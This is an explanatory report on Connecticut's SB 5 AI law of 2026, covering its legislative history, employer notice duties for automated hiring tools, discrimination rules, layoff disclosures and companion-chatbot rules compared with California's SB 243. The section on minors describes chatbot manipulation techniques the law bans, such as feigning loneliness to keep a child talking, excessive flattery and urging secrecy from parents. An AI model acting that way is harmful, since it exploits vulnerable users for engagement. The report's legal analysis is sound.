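# Connecticut's SB 5 and the State AI Laws of 2026: Disclosure, Risk Mandates and Federal Preemption

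## How Connecticut came to pass SB 5

SB 5 is a Connecticut statute on artificial intelligence and online platforms that Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026. It is formally Public Act 26-15, and the only title in the enacted text is *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), though some supporters call it the C.A.R.T. Act, for Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency. Its best-known part requires employers to tell workers and job applicants when software is a substantial factor in decisions about them. Other parts set rules for companion chatbots, protect whistleblowers at companies that train the largest AI models, require the makers of popular image, audio and video generators to mark the generated content, and restrict personalised social media feeds for minors. Much of the rest of its 39 sections concerns the state itself: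 an online AI academy, a working group, several studies, and limits on how state agencies buy and use AI.

### Why a state wrote it

Congress has passed no general statute on AI, and states may legislate on almost any subject unless the Constitution or a valid federal law prevents it. States have had their own laws on consumer fraud and job discrimination for decades, and SB 5 builds on both. A breach of its employment notice rules counts as an unfair trade practice under an existing Connecticut statute, and two other sections amend the state's lists of discriminatory employment practices. Older federal statutes still apply, so an employer who rejects applicants because of race breaks federal civil rights law whether a manager or a program made the decision.

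Governor Ned Lamont wrote the law with Attorney General William Tong and State Senator James Maroney, and the three said they acted because the federal government had not, according to *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026). In December 2025, President Trump had signed an executive order against state AI laws and warned states not to regulate AI. Six months later, other states were increasingly doing so, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (Associated Press, June 2026).

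### The terms of the argument

A developer makes an AI system, and a deployer uses it on people. If a software firm sells a program that ranks résumés and a hospital uses it to hire nurses, the firm is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. In SB 5's employment sections, a company that "intentionally and substantially modifies" a tool also counts as a developer, so a hospital that rebuilt the program for its own use could be both.

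A disclosure duty requires someone to tell a person that AI is in use, how it works or what result it gave. Before choosing, the hospital might have to tell every applicant in writing that a program will score the applications. A risk mandate requires someone to look for harm and reduce it, whether or not the applicant is told. Under such a mandate, the hospital would have to check, for example, whether the program gives older nurses lower scores and, if so, act on it. SB 5 imposes a risk mandate on state agencies, which must complete an impact assessment (a written study of a system's likely effects) for AI they buy and publish it at least sixty days before they start using the system.

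Disparate impact is discrimination by effect. If the hospital rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment, and that rule excludes far more women than men, it has a disparate impact on women even though it never mentions sex. This matters for hiring software because a program can learn such a rule from past hiring data without anyone choosing it.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It is express when Congress writes it into a statute. For example, the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids states to impose liability inconsistent with its rules on children's data, and SB 5's social media section includes an exception meant to avoid conflict with that act. Preemption is implied when the statute has no such clause but a court finds that the state law conflicts with federal law or that federal regulation leaves no room for state law. If a federal rule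 required employers to keep hiring scores confidential and a state law required them to reveal the scores, the federal rule would preempt the state law.

How much state law survives a federal standard depends on whether that standard is a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so Connecticut can require employers to pay more. States cannot require nutrition labels that differ from the federal one, because that standard is a ceiling.

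### The bills of 2024 and 2025

Maroney, a Democrat from Milford who co-chairs the legislature's General Law Committee, had tried twice before. Both earlier bills were numbered SB 2 and had the same title, so they are easy to confuse.

The first was a risk mandate. The committee's text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which an AI system "materially increases the risk of any unjustified differential treatment or impact" on a protected group. This definition covered effects as well as motives and included harm that had not happened yet, so a company could not have satisfied the law by waiting for complaints. StateScoop reported at the time that the requirements applied to companies that develop or use "high-risk" systems in decisions on matters such as education, employment and financial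 services. Those companies would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and carry out impact assessments. Colorado adopted a law on the same model a month later.

The bill moved easily at first. LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows that the General Law Committee approved it 22 to 0 in March and the Judiciary Committee approved it 29 to 6 in April. The Senate passed it 24 to 12 on 24 April, with Democrats in favour and Republicans opposed, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). The last entry in LegiScan's record is the bill's arrival on the House calendar the next day.

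Governor Lamont was the obstacle to the bill. Connecticut Public (2024) reported that the Senate vote came as a surprise, two days after an offer of compromise had failed to win him over. He thought the measure was premature and better left to a federal or multi-state effort, and he worried about economic damage in a state that was trying to build up a technology sector. Maroney had already made concessions, but they were not enough to win Lamont's support. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024), a report by the state's main business association, noted that the version before the Senate made a series of changes to the regulatory framework first proposed.

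The second SB 2 followed in January 2025 and again proposed risk mandates. In *Connecticut Proposes Groundbreaking AI Regulation*, which was later updated to cover this bill, Werner (2024) called its framework one of the most comprehensive that any state had considered. According to the bill history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the bill cleared three committees between March and May, and the Senate amended it twice and passed it on 14 May. It went onto the House calendar two days later. Werner confirms that the House did not vote on it before the session adjourned.

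The bill history does not show whether the governor, a lack of time or a shortage of votes kept the 2025 bill off the House floor. A newspaper report reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) called the eventual compromise on SB 5 a "sharp change from recent years", and the plural suggests that Lamont's resistance outlasted the 2024 session. What SB 5 kept and dropped from the failed bills is another hint. Both bills had included an AI academy, and the 2025 bill also had a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies could test products under relaxed rules. SB 5 creates the academy and orders a plan for the sandbox, but it leaves out the risk mandates on private companies' high-risk systems.

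### From committee bill to law

The third attempt began on 4 February 2026, and its early progress looked much like that of the other two. LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026) lists votes of 21 to 0 in the General Law Committee on 16 March, 33 to 7 in Judiciary on 10 April, and 41 to 12 in Appropriations a week later.

On 21 April, the Senate replaced everything after the bill's enacting clause with 71 pages of new text. The Connecticut General Assembly lists the amendment as LCO 4418, with Maroney among its 28 sponsors. The Senate passed the amended bill 32 to 4 the same day. On 1 May, the House debated it for more than two and a half hours, adopted the same amendment and passed the bill 131 to 17, with three members absent. Every no vote in either chamber came from a Republican. But most Senate Republicans, who had voted as a bloc against the 2024 bill, voted yes, and only Rob Sampson, Tony Hwang,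 Eric Berthel and Ryan Fazio voted no. LegiScan labels the bill "broadly bipartisan", which describes the votes better than the sponsors, only one of whom, Representative Tom Delnicki, is a Republican.

Lamont probably signed this bill partly because it contained one of his own. The amendment added a section on social media and minors to SB 5 that closely matches House Bill 5037, which LegiList's bill tracker, *Social Media / Online Safety Bills*, lists with the governor as sponsor. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of HB 5037, *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms* (2026), describes the same age checks, parental permission and mental health warnings.

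Lamont's view of the federal government's role had also shifted. In 2024 he wanted to leave AI to a federal or multi-state effort, but in the signing statement he declared that "we can no longer wait for Washington". He was talking about parents' control over digital tools, so the line is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about AI in hiring. Judging by the drafts, a simpler explanation for his support is that the bill had moved much closer to his position.

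### What changed between the drafts and the Act

The risk mandates on private employers were dropped before the Senate amendment. The February committee bill, published by the Connecticut General Assembly, relied on notices, rights for people who received unfavourable decisions, and a stronger rule against discrimination. Its employment sections did not require employers to assess their tools for bias or run a risk-management programme. The substitute sent to the Senate in April, File 338 (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), trimmed those rights, and the amendment removed most of what was left.

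| | Committee bill, February | Substitute, April | The Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A "process" that makes, assists in or figures in the course of a decision | A "process" whose output affects the outcome and is more than a minimal factor | A "technology" whose output is a substantial factor in a decision |
| After a decision against someone | Reasons; a chance to see and correct the data; an appeal over wrong data, with human review if feasible | Reasons; a chance to see and correct personal data that came from elsewhere | No further duty |
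| Discrimination through software | Unlawful to use a process that has a discriminatory effect | Same as February | Use of the technology is no defence |
| Evidence of bias testing | The commission or court must consider it, or the lack of it | Same as February | The commission or court may consider it |
| Who can sue over an AI companion's conduct towards a minor | The attorney general, and the user or a parent | Same as February | The attorney general only |

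The new test for a substantial factor probably matters more than the change from "automated employment-related decision process" to "technology", which lawyers notice first. In both drafts, a factor was substantial if it helped in making a decision and was "capable of altering the outcome". Under the Act, it must be one that "meaningfully alters the outcome". A score that a recruiter looked at and then ignored could have met the drafts' definition but would be hard to fit into the Act's.

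The Act also made a less visible change to the notice that employers give before a decision. Both drafts made it a discriminatory practice to use such a tool without first telling the person its trade name and the types and sources of personal information it would analyse. Failing to give notice would have joined refusing to hire someone because of race among the practices that can be the basis for a discrimination complaint to the state's human rights commission. The Act keeps most of the notice's content, and gives workers a fuller notice than the drafts' separate consumer-protection section did, but it moves the duty from discrimination law to sections that only the attorney general can enforce. It also drops a line that would have told people about their right under the state's privacy law to opt out of certain processing of their data.

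Frontier developers, the companies that train the models requiring the most computation, also got lighter duties. The February bill required large developers to investigate when an employee reported a catastrophic danger and, if the report proved right, to "immediately take action to eliminate such danger". The Act keeps the anonymous reporting channel and the updates to the employee but omits the requirement to act, which was a risk mandate.

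The amendment that took away a rejected applicant's right to reasons also added provisions to the bill. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), a section-by-section analysis dated the day after the Senate vote, lists other provisions that were removed, including a duty to make synthetic content detectable, a provision on AI and state employees' collective bargaining, and a safe harbour programme for companies. The additions it lists are provenance data for AI-made media, a pilot programme for independent verification of AI models, and rules on state agencies' own use of AI, including the impact assessments that agencies must complete.

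Some legal guides to SB 5 attribute provisions from these drafts to the Act. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* says the Act provides for explanations of adverse decisions, correction rights and an appeal with human review, a combination found only in the February bill. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* includes the duty to mark synthetic content that the amendment removed. Mondaq's *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* uses "process" as the Act's own term, a sign that it is based on a superseded text. It also lists recruiting among the decisions covered, although the amendment removed "recruit" from the definition.

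Sources also disagree about the signing date. The Connecticut General Assembly's bill history and the last page of the Act both give 27 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act Concerning Online Safety* gives 11 May, but that was the day the bill received its public act number, and it did not reach Lamont until 14 May. Robinson Cole's *Using AI in Recruiting, Hiring or Other Employment Decisions* (2026) gives 29 May. The governor's office announced the signing on 2 June without saying when it had taken place.

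## What SB 5 requires when employers use AI in decisions about workers

As enacted, SB 5 has three sets of rules for employers. Sections 7 to 12 require notices to applicants and workers, sections 13 and 14 amend the state's discrimination law, and section 26 adds a question to the notices that employers file before mass layoffs. The rules on discrimination and layoffs have applied since 1 October 2026. Employers do not have to give the new notices until 1 October 2027.

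### Which tools the Act covers

The Act calls an automated employment tool "automated employment-related decision technology". Under section 7, a tool qualifies if it "processes personal data and uses computation to generate any output" and that output is a substantial factor in an employment-related decision. The output can be a prediction, a ranking, a score, a recommendation or "other information".

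This definition does not require AI. An online form that rejects everyone who ticks "no" beside "Do you hold a nursing licence?" uses computation and settles the outcome, so it appears to qualify just as a machine-learning model does. Section 7 exempts everyday software, including word processors, spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters, but only to the extent that the software does not make or materially influence the decision. A spreadsheet formula that ranks applicants by exam marks would not be exempt.

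Section 7 also exempts systems whose use is "incidental" to the decision, which would probably include a calendar program that books interviews. The last exemption covers purely descriptive, diagnostic or statistical information that nobody relies on to make the decision, such as a chart of how many applicants live in each county.

The Act covers decisions to hire, promote, discipline or discharge someone, renew a contract, choose people for training or an apprenticeship, or set the terms and conditions of a job. It excludes minor changes to tasks, hours or assignments, and decisions on health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring, though Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) lists scheduling algorithms among the covered tools. Moore & Van Allen include targeted job advertising, which the April draft covered, according to the Connecticut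 General Assembly (2026) analysis. The Act has no such provision, and the Senate also removed "recruit" from the list of decisions, so the Act probably doesn't cover software that chooses who sees an advertisement.

The exemption for productivity monitoring is likely to cause disputes. A warehouse that times how fast each worker packs boxes and dismisses the slowest tenth could call this a decision about productivity monitoring and give no notice. But the Act expressly covers discipline and discharge, and the exemption would remove much of that coverage if it reached every dismissal based on monitored output. The exemption makes more sense if it covers decisions about how to monitor workers but not what the employer does to them afterwards.

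### When an output is a substantial factor

Section 7 lists constraints, rankings, scores, recommendations and classifications as examples of a factor that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision, but it does not define "meaningfully".

A hospital might receive 400 applications for ten nursing jobs. If a program ranks them and a recruiter reads only the top 40, the other 360 are rejected because of the ranking. The hospital would struggle to deny that the ranking was a substantial factor, even though a person chose every nurse it hired. If the recruiter reads all 400 and looks at the ranking only after choosing, the hospital can argue that the program altered nothing. The case is harder if the recruiter reads every application with a score printed at the top, because the hospital then has to judge how far the score sways its staff. The employment sections do not require it to write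 that judgement down or show it to anyone.

Timing is also a problem, because the notice is due before the decision, when nobody can be sure whether the score will change the result. The wording of section 10 partly solves this. Once a tool qualifies, the employer must give notice whenever it uses the tool to generate an output "for the purpose of making" a decision, so the hospital could not withhold notice from an applicant merely because her rank turned out not to matter.

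The duties apply to deployers, meaning any "person doing business in the state" who puts a covered tool into use there. The definition sets no minimum number of employees, so it includes a dental practice with four staff. The deployer doesn't have to be the employer, so a recruitment agency that runs the tool can also qualify. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* says the law protects employees and job applicants in Connecticut. Moore & Van Allen adds that an employer based elsewhere may be covered if Connecticut residents can apply for a position located in the state or work remotely.

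### What the developer must tell the employer

Section 8 requires the developer of a tool to give the deployer all the information it needs for its own notices. Mintz's *Connecticut is the Latest State to Pass AI Legislation Impacting Employers* points out that the Act does not specify what this information is. It probably matches what the notices must contain, which is the tool's purpose, the personal data it analyses, where the data come from and how the tool assesses them. The notices need not include error rates or the results of bias tests, so a developer that knows its tool gives older nurses lower scores has no duty under section 8 to tell the hospital.

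The developer has no obligations unless someone advertised, marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed the tool to influence employment decisions. If a manager pastes 50 résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best five, the employer may well owe each applicant a notice, but the chatbot's maker probably does not have to help write it. The manager would then have to explain how the chatbot assesses personal data without having a right to that information.

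A developer can also take over the employer's notice duties through a binding contract that clearly identifies which duties have moved. Moore & Van Allen see this as an option for developers who would rather write the notices than share details of their product. *Connecticut's New AI Law Mandates Disclosure of Automated Employment-Related Decision Technology* (Evans, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether developers will volunteer to take on these duties to attract customers.

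### What the employer must tell applicants and workers

The employer has two notice duties, and a single tool can trigger both. Section 9 covers tools intended to interact with people, such as a chatbot that conducts first interviews. The employer must make sure that everyone who interacts with the tool is told so in plain language, unless it would be obvious to a reasonable person. The section does not require the notice to be in writing or set a deadline for it.

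Section 10 is more demanding. Before the decision, the employer must give the applicant or worker a written notice with:

- the fact that it has deployed an automated employment tool;
- the tool's purpose and the nature of the decision;
- the tool's trade name;
- the categories of personal data that the tool will analyse, and how it will assess them in reaching a decision;
- the sources of those data;
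- the employer's contact details.

The Act does not prescribe specific wording for the notice. The hospital could probably comply with a paragraph on its application page. The paragraph would name the program and state that it scores applications to help choose whom to interview. It would list the data used (work history, qualifications and test answers) and their sources (the application form and a testing company). It would also state that the program compares each applicant with nurses who have done well at the hospital, and give an email address. An applicant could read this seconds before pressing "submit", because the Act sets no minimum time between the notice and the decision.

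The phrase "plain language" appears in section 9 but not in section 10, so section 10's notice, which is longer and more technical, has no readability standard. The April draft set a readability standard for its notice of an adverse decision. It also required that notice to be accessible to people with disabilities and available in every language the employer normally used with the public.

Trade secrets could leave a gap in the hardest part of the notice, the explanation of how the tool assesses people. Section 11 does not require developers or employers to reveal trade secrets or other legally protected information, but anyone who withholds such information must tell the person who would have received it and state the legal basis. If the developer treats its scoring method as a trade secret, the hospital will learn that something is missing and why. It will still have to tell applicants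 how the program assesses their data, and the Act does not explain how it should do so without that information.

### When each duty starts

| Section | Duty | Starts | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Developer gives the employer information for its notices | 1 October 2027 | Tools marketed, configured, sold or otherwise supplied for employment decisions |
| 9 | Employer tells people they are interacting with a tool | 1 October 2027 | Tools intended to interact with applicants or workers, unless this is obvious |
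| 10 | Employer gives written notice before a decision | 1 October 2027 | Covered tools whose output the employer uses to make the decision |
| 13 and 14 | Employer cannot use the tool as a defence to a discrimination complaint | 1 October 2026 | Covered tools, whenever the employer adopted them |
| 26 | Employer tells the labour department whether layoffs relate to AI or other technological change | 1 October 2026 | Layoffs that require notice to the department under federal law |

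Sections 8 to 11 formally took effect in October 2026, but the duties are written to start in 2027. This probably explains a mistake by the Connecticut Attorney General's office, which will enforce them. Its September press release, *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026), lists written notice among the rights that people would have "beginning October 1, 2026". Epstein Becker Green's *Frances Green Authors Article in Databird Business Journal* gives October 2026 as the start for the provisions that divide duties between developers and employers. Companies can indeed already sign contracts dividing those duties, but there will be no notice duties to transfer until 2027.

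The law is less clear about tools that employers already use. Sections 9 and 10 apply to someone who "deploys" a tool on or after 1 October 2027, and section 7 defines deploying as putting a tool into use. A hospital that installed its program in 2025 might argue that it deployed the program then and never has to give notice. Moore & Van Allen's summary, which refers to tools "deployed on or after October 1, 2027", is consistent with that argument. Evans and colleagues instead apply the duties to any use of a tool from that date. Section 10 supports their reading because it connects deployment to generating an output for a decision about a particular person, which happens again with every applicant. The hospital's argument would also let employers avoid the duties by putting tools into use before the deadline.

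### Risk assessments, reasons, correction and human review

Published summaries disagree about whether the Act requires anything beyond these notices. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5*, the Act puts disclosure ahead of rules on how companies design or audit their tools. Evans and colleagues also describe the employer's duties as disclosure. The Act's text supports this reading on every disputed point.

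The employment sections do not require companies to set up governance programmes or carry out risk assessments, although Faegre Drinker tells companies that they must do both. Section 38 requires impact assessments only from state agencies, so a private hospital that buys a hiring program does not need one. Sections 7 to 14 also lack two provisions that Faegre Drinker describes: a presumption that companies used reasonable care if they complied with the Act, and a defence for companies that discover a violation by red-teaming (attacking their own system to expose its faults), fix it and follow a recognised risk framework. The presumption would have little use there anyway, because those sections impose no duty of care. Faegre Drinker's claims fit the risk mandates in Connecticut's failed bills much better and may be left over from them.

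The most common error in descriptions of the Act is to say that it requires employers to explain adverse decisions. Moore & Van Allen makes this error, as does Holland & Knight's client alert *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026), though the alert correctly says that the Act requires no risk assessments. The April draft would have required employers to give reasons, including how much the tool contributed to the decision. The only written notice required by the final Act comes before the decision is made, so it cannot give the reasons for it.

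The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) covers the amended bill, but it introduces the contents of the notice with a phrase left over from the analysis of the April draft, "If the decision is not adverse". The phrase made sense there because adverse decisions required extra information. It would be unworkable in the Act, because the notice is due before there is a result.

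The Act also gives applicants no right to see or correct their data. A notice might show that the hospital's program used records from a background-check company, but SB 5 would not let the applicant inspect those records. According to a Connecticut General Assembly (2026) committee report, supporters of the dropped right compared it to the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people dispute the information behind credit decisions.

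The Act also does not provide for an appeal or human review. An employer that gives notice and does not discriminate may let a program reject people without human involvement.

The Holland & Knight alert also lists the line about opting out of data processing as a current duty, although the Senate removed it. The alert adds that the opt-out right does not apply to employment. If that is correct, workers lost very little from the removal.

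### Who enforces the notice rules

Under section 12, a breach of sections 8 to 11 is an unfair or deceptive trade practice, and only the attorney general can bring a case. The part of the unfair trade practices law that normally allows private lawsuits does not apply, and the section states that the notice rules create no private right of action. A nurse who never received a notice can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue the hospital for failing to provide it.

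Section 12 sets no fine. The remedies come from the general trade practices law and are expected to include civil penalties, according to a short summary on Mondaq. The Act does not specify whether a hospital that fails to notify 400 applicants has committed one violation or 400. The attorney general could argue for 400, because the hospital owes each applicant a notice.

Employers have no right to fix a violation before the attorney general sues. For violations on or before 31 December 2027, he may send a notice of violation if he thinks the employer can fix the problem, and may sue if the employer has not done so within 60 days. He can also sue without sending a notice of violation. Faegre Drinker wrongly describes a mandatory cure period from October 2026 to September 2027, which would have ended the day before employers had to give any notices. The optional cure process will cover violations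 in only the first 92 days of the employers' duties. It is also unclear how an employer that failed to give notice before a decision could cure that failure afterwards, though it could at least correct the process for later applicants.

### Discrimination complaints and bias tests

Rejected applicants who seek a remedy themselves have to rely on ordinary discrimination law. According to Ogletree Deakins, people can still sue under Connecticut's employment discrimination statute over discriminatory hiring, including hiring that involves an automated tool. They can also file a complaint with the state's Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities.

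Sections 13 and 14 add that using an automated employment tool "shall not be a defense" to such a complaint. Section 13 amends the main list of protected characteristics, which includes race, religion, age, sex and disability, and section 14 amends a separate statute on sexual orientation and civil union status. If the hospital's program pushes older nurses down its ranking, the hospital cannot escape liability by arguing that the program made the choice or that a vendor built it. But the applicant still has to prove discrimination, and the new language does not make using a tool suspicious in itself.

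The sentence applies to complaints against employers. The Act did not add it to the neighbouring provisions on employment agencies and unions, though an agency probably still could not defend itself by blaming its software. Vendors may also face claims, because the statute already forbids anyone, employer or not, to aid a discriminatory employment practice. In *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026), employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb said that courts are letting claims against vendors go forward, but that this "doesn't take the employer off the hook".

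Whether an applicant can win by showing only that a tool has discriminatory effects depends on law outside SB 5. The drafts banned such effects, but the Act instead adds a sentence to the existing ban on refusing to hire someone "because of" a protected characteristic. Mintz and the short Mondaq summary both conclude that employers remain liable when a tool has a disparate impact. If they are right, that liability comes from existing law, and SB 5 only confirms that employers cannot avoid it by using software.

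Bias testing can help an employer, but the Act does not make it a defence, and Faegre Drinker is right that it is "not a safe harbor". The commission or court "may consider" evidence of anti-bias testing and similar efforts, including how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. Supporters of the bill described an earlier version of this clause as a defence, according to the committee report. Evans and colleagues expect the evidence to matter mainly in disparate impact cases, where an employer might use it to show that it tried to limit the harm or that its selection criteria were job-related.

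Tests can also hurt the employer that ran them. If the hospital's own test showed that the program marked down older nurses and the hospital kept using it, the court may consider both the result and the hospital's failure to respond. Moore & Van Allen therefore recommend involving lawyers early. They cite a ruling of 29 May 2026 in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case against the hiring-software company Workday. A judge in California ruled that attorney-client privilege protected bias-testing data because lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. However, an employer that keeps its tests secret cannot also offer them as evidence of its good behaviour.

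Because the Act requires no bias audit, an employer may decide that it is safer not to test. The drafts would have made this choice riskier by requiring the commission or court to consider a lack of testing. The Act mentions only evidence that testing took place, but it does not stop an applicant from pointing out that the employer did not test.

A developer can also ask an outside body to verify its AI model under the voluntary pilot programme in section 33. Courts can admit evidence of this verification only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, so it will not help in a discrimination case.

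### Telling the state when AI is behind a layoff

Section 26 builds on the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires larger employers to give 60 days' warning of plant closings and mass layoffs. An employer that files such a notice with Connecticut's labour department must now disclose whether the job cuts are "related to" its use of AI or another technological change.

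Employers will not have to answer this question for many layoffs. According to the Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN* page, the federal law applies to employers with at least 100 full-time workers. They must file a notice if closing a facility or unit puts 50 or more people out of work, if they lay off 50 to 499 people who make up at least 33 per cent of the workforce at a site, or if they lay off 500 or more at one site. A company that lays off 150 of the 600 people at an office, without closing a unit, is under the threshold because 150 is only a quarter of the workforce. Several smaller layoffs within 90 days can count together unless they have separate causes.

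The answer may also be less informative than it seems, because an employer could truthfully answer yes whether it had installed a chatbot or bought a new packing machine. "Related to" is also undefined. Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* takes it to mean that technology was a contributing factor. That reading is sensible, but it would include a layoff caused mostly by falling sales if technology also contributed. The labour commissioner decides the form of the disclosure and could make the answer more informative by asking about AI separately. The department's page on the notices lists what they should contain and does not mention AI.

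Section 26 requires employers to make the disclosure to the department, but not to the workers who are losing their jobs. It sets no penalty, and section 12 does not cover it, so the attorney general cannot use section 12 against an employer that gives a false answer or none. Unless another law applies, the state has to rely on employers to answer honestly.

Even imperfect answers could be useful to the state, which has little information of its own on how many jobs AI replaces. Section 29 requires the University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy to study how to track AI-related layoffs and report by 1 January 2027, three months after the new disclosures began. Employers across the United States have cited AI for 142,393 job cuts so far in 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, according to Challenger, Gray and Christmas figures reported by Giella. At the same point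 in 2025, they had cited it for 54,694. California adopted a similar disclosure rule for layoffs in September 2026, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

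## What SB 5 requires of chatbots, frontier developers and AI-made media

The employment sections mostly require companies to disclose information. Other parts of SB 5 also regulate how products behave, especially sections 4 to 6, which set rules for AI companions from 1 January 2027.

### Which chatbots count as AI companions

SB 5, as enacted, defines an AI companion as a chatbot that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever provides the companion to users in Connecticut.

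This definition covers much more than apps sold as virtual friends. A general-purpose assistant that remembers past conversations and answers warmly seems to meet both parts of it. Section 4 exempts chatbots for customer service, productivity, education and similar work, but only if they serve no other purpose and nobody markets them as companions. An assistant that helps people with both spreadsheets and break-ups would not be exempt.

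California's SB 243 is the closest counterpart to Connecticut's chatbot rules. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines companion chatbots in nearly the same words as SB 5 but adds that they must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", which gives makers of general assistants slightly more room to argue that the law does not apply to them. Idaho's and Iowa's laws are broader and cover "conversational AI services" even when no lasting relationship is possible, according to Morrison Foerster, a law firm that compared SB 5 with other states' laws.

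Section 4 also exempts smart speakers, video game characters that can discuss only the game, narrow single-purpose tools, and health-care software. The health-care software must not present itself as human, have human-like features or aim to meet emotional needs, and Ropes & Gray advises health-care organisations to check each of these conditions. An app that reminds patients to take their pills could lose this exemption if its designers gave it a name and a cheerful personality, though it might still qualify for the exemption for narrow tools.

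The last exemption is oddly drafted because it excludes companies from a definition of chatbots. It says that an AI companion does not include any "individual or entity" that supplies a model to someone else and does not "solely determine" how users will encounter it. The aim is presumably to put the duties on the company that runs an app, not on the laboratory that licensed the model to it. But the operator of an app that lets users design their own characters could argue that it doesn't solely determine the use either. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would exempt some of the products that the sections most clearly target.

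### Self-harm and disclosure

SB 5 sets safety rules for chatbots that act as a friend, whether the user is a minor or an adult. If a user writes something "clearly indicating" a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, the chatbot must detect it using evidence-based methods and refer the user to help, including the 988 suicide prevention line. If the user writes something similar later, the chatbot must refer them to mental health services in a way that follows clinical best practice. The operator must also take steps to prevent output that encourages suicide, self-harm or imminent violence, and must post its protocol on its website.

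California's protocol differs slightly from Connecticut's. It does not mention violence, but it is meant to prevent any "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", whereas Connecticut's addresses content that encourages such acts.

Connecticut requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop an AI companion from claiming to be human. They must also notify users, but only if the companion would lead a reasonable user to believe it was a person. They can either keep a written notice on the screen throughout or give one at the start of the first conversation in any 24 hours and repeat it every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. Morrison Foerster places this at the stricter end of the state laws, since California and Oregon require a reminder only every three hours for minors and no repeats for adults.

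That ranking holds only for chatbots that someone could mistake for a human. SB 243 requires the three-hour reminder for every user the operator knows is a minor, even if the chatbot is obviously a machine, and the reminder must also suggest a break. If the girl's friend is a cartoon dragon that no reasonable person would take for a human, the operator must remind her in California but not in Connecticut.

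### Rules for minors

Section 6 applies when the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18, whereas SB 243's special duties apply only when the operator knows. An operator in Connecticut therefore cannot ignore signs that a user is a minor, such as repeated mentions of ninth-grade homework, but neither law requires operators to check users' ages.

A user's false birth date might protect the operator. Section 6 excuses an operator that had reason to believe, "before providing" the companion, that the user was an adult. If a girl claimed to be 25 when she signed up and later mentioned her homework, the operator could argue that it was still entitled to rely on the age she gave. The attorney general could answer that the operator provides the companion anew with each conversation.

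Once section 6 applies, the operator must have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the chatbot from encouraging the girl to harm herself or others, starve herself, or drink or take drugs illegally. The measures must also prevent it from having romantic or sexual conversations with her, or discouraging her from seeking help from a professional or a suitable adult.

The section then lists eight manipulative techniques for keeping a minor talking. If the girl says she is going to bed, the chatbot may not act lonely or hurt to make her stay. It may not praise her excessively, encourage her to keep secrets from her parents, or suggest that the friendship depends on her buying something. SB 243 has nothing comparable. Its content rules for minors cover only sexually explicit images and chatbots that directly urge a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

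A chatbot may offer mental health services to a minor only if its designers built it for that purpose, followed clinical best practice and made clear who is accountable for harm. The minor and any therapist treating them must be able to find out easily what the chatbot cannot do and what it does with the minor's data. The chatbot must disclose at the start of every session that it is not a licensed professional, and nobody may market it as a substitute for one.

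Two phrases could weaken the rules for minors. The Act does not define "industry standards", so an operator may be able to comply by doing little if most others do the same. The ban on manipulation covers techniques "intended to extend interaction", so the attorney general may need internal documents to prove intent. An operator whose chatbot flatters everyone could claim that the flattery was an unintended result of training and not a way to keep users online.

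Operators must also give minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. Operators don't have to set a time limit themselves.

| | Connecticut, SB 5 | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules for minors apply | The operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is under 18 | The operator knows that the user is a minor |
| Reminder to minors that the chatbot is AI | Hourly or permanently on screen, if a reasonable user would think it human | At least every three hours, with a suggestion to take a break |
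| Content rules for minors | Self-harm, violence, eating disorders, drugs, romance, sex, manipulation | Sexually explicit conduct |
| Reports to the state | None | Yearly from 1 July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals |
| Who can sue under the law | The attorney general | Anyone whom a violation injures |

### Enforcement, and California's newer law

A breach of Connecticut's companion rules is an unfair trade practice, and only the attorney general can enforce them. Under the general trade practices law, courts can impose civil penalties of up to $5,000 for wilful violations, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. Section 5 contains two sentences ruling out private lawsuits that section 6 lacks, and a parent might argue that the omission allows them to sue under section 6. But both sections reserve enforcement "solely" to the attorney general, so that argument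 would probably fail. If the chatbot harmed the girl, her parents would have to rely on other law, such as product liability.

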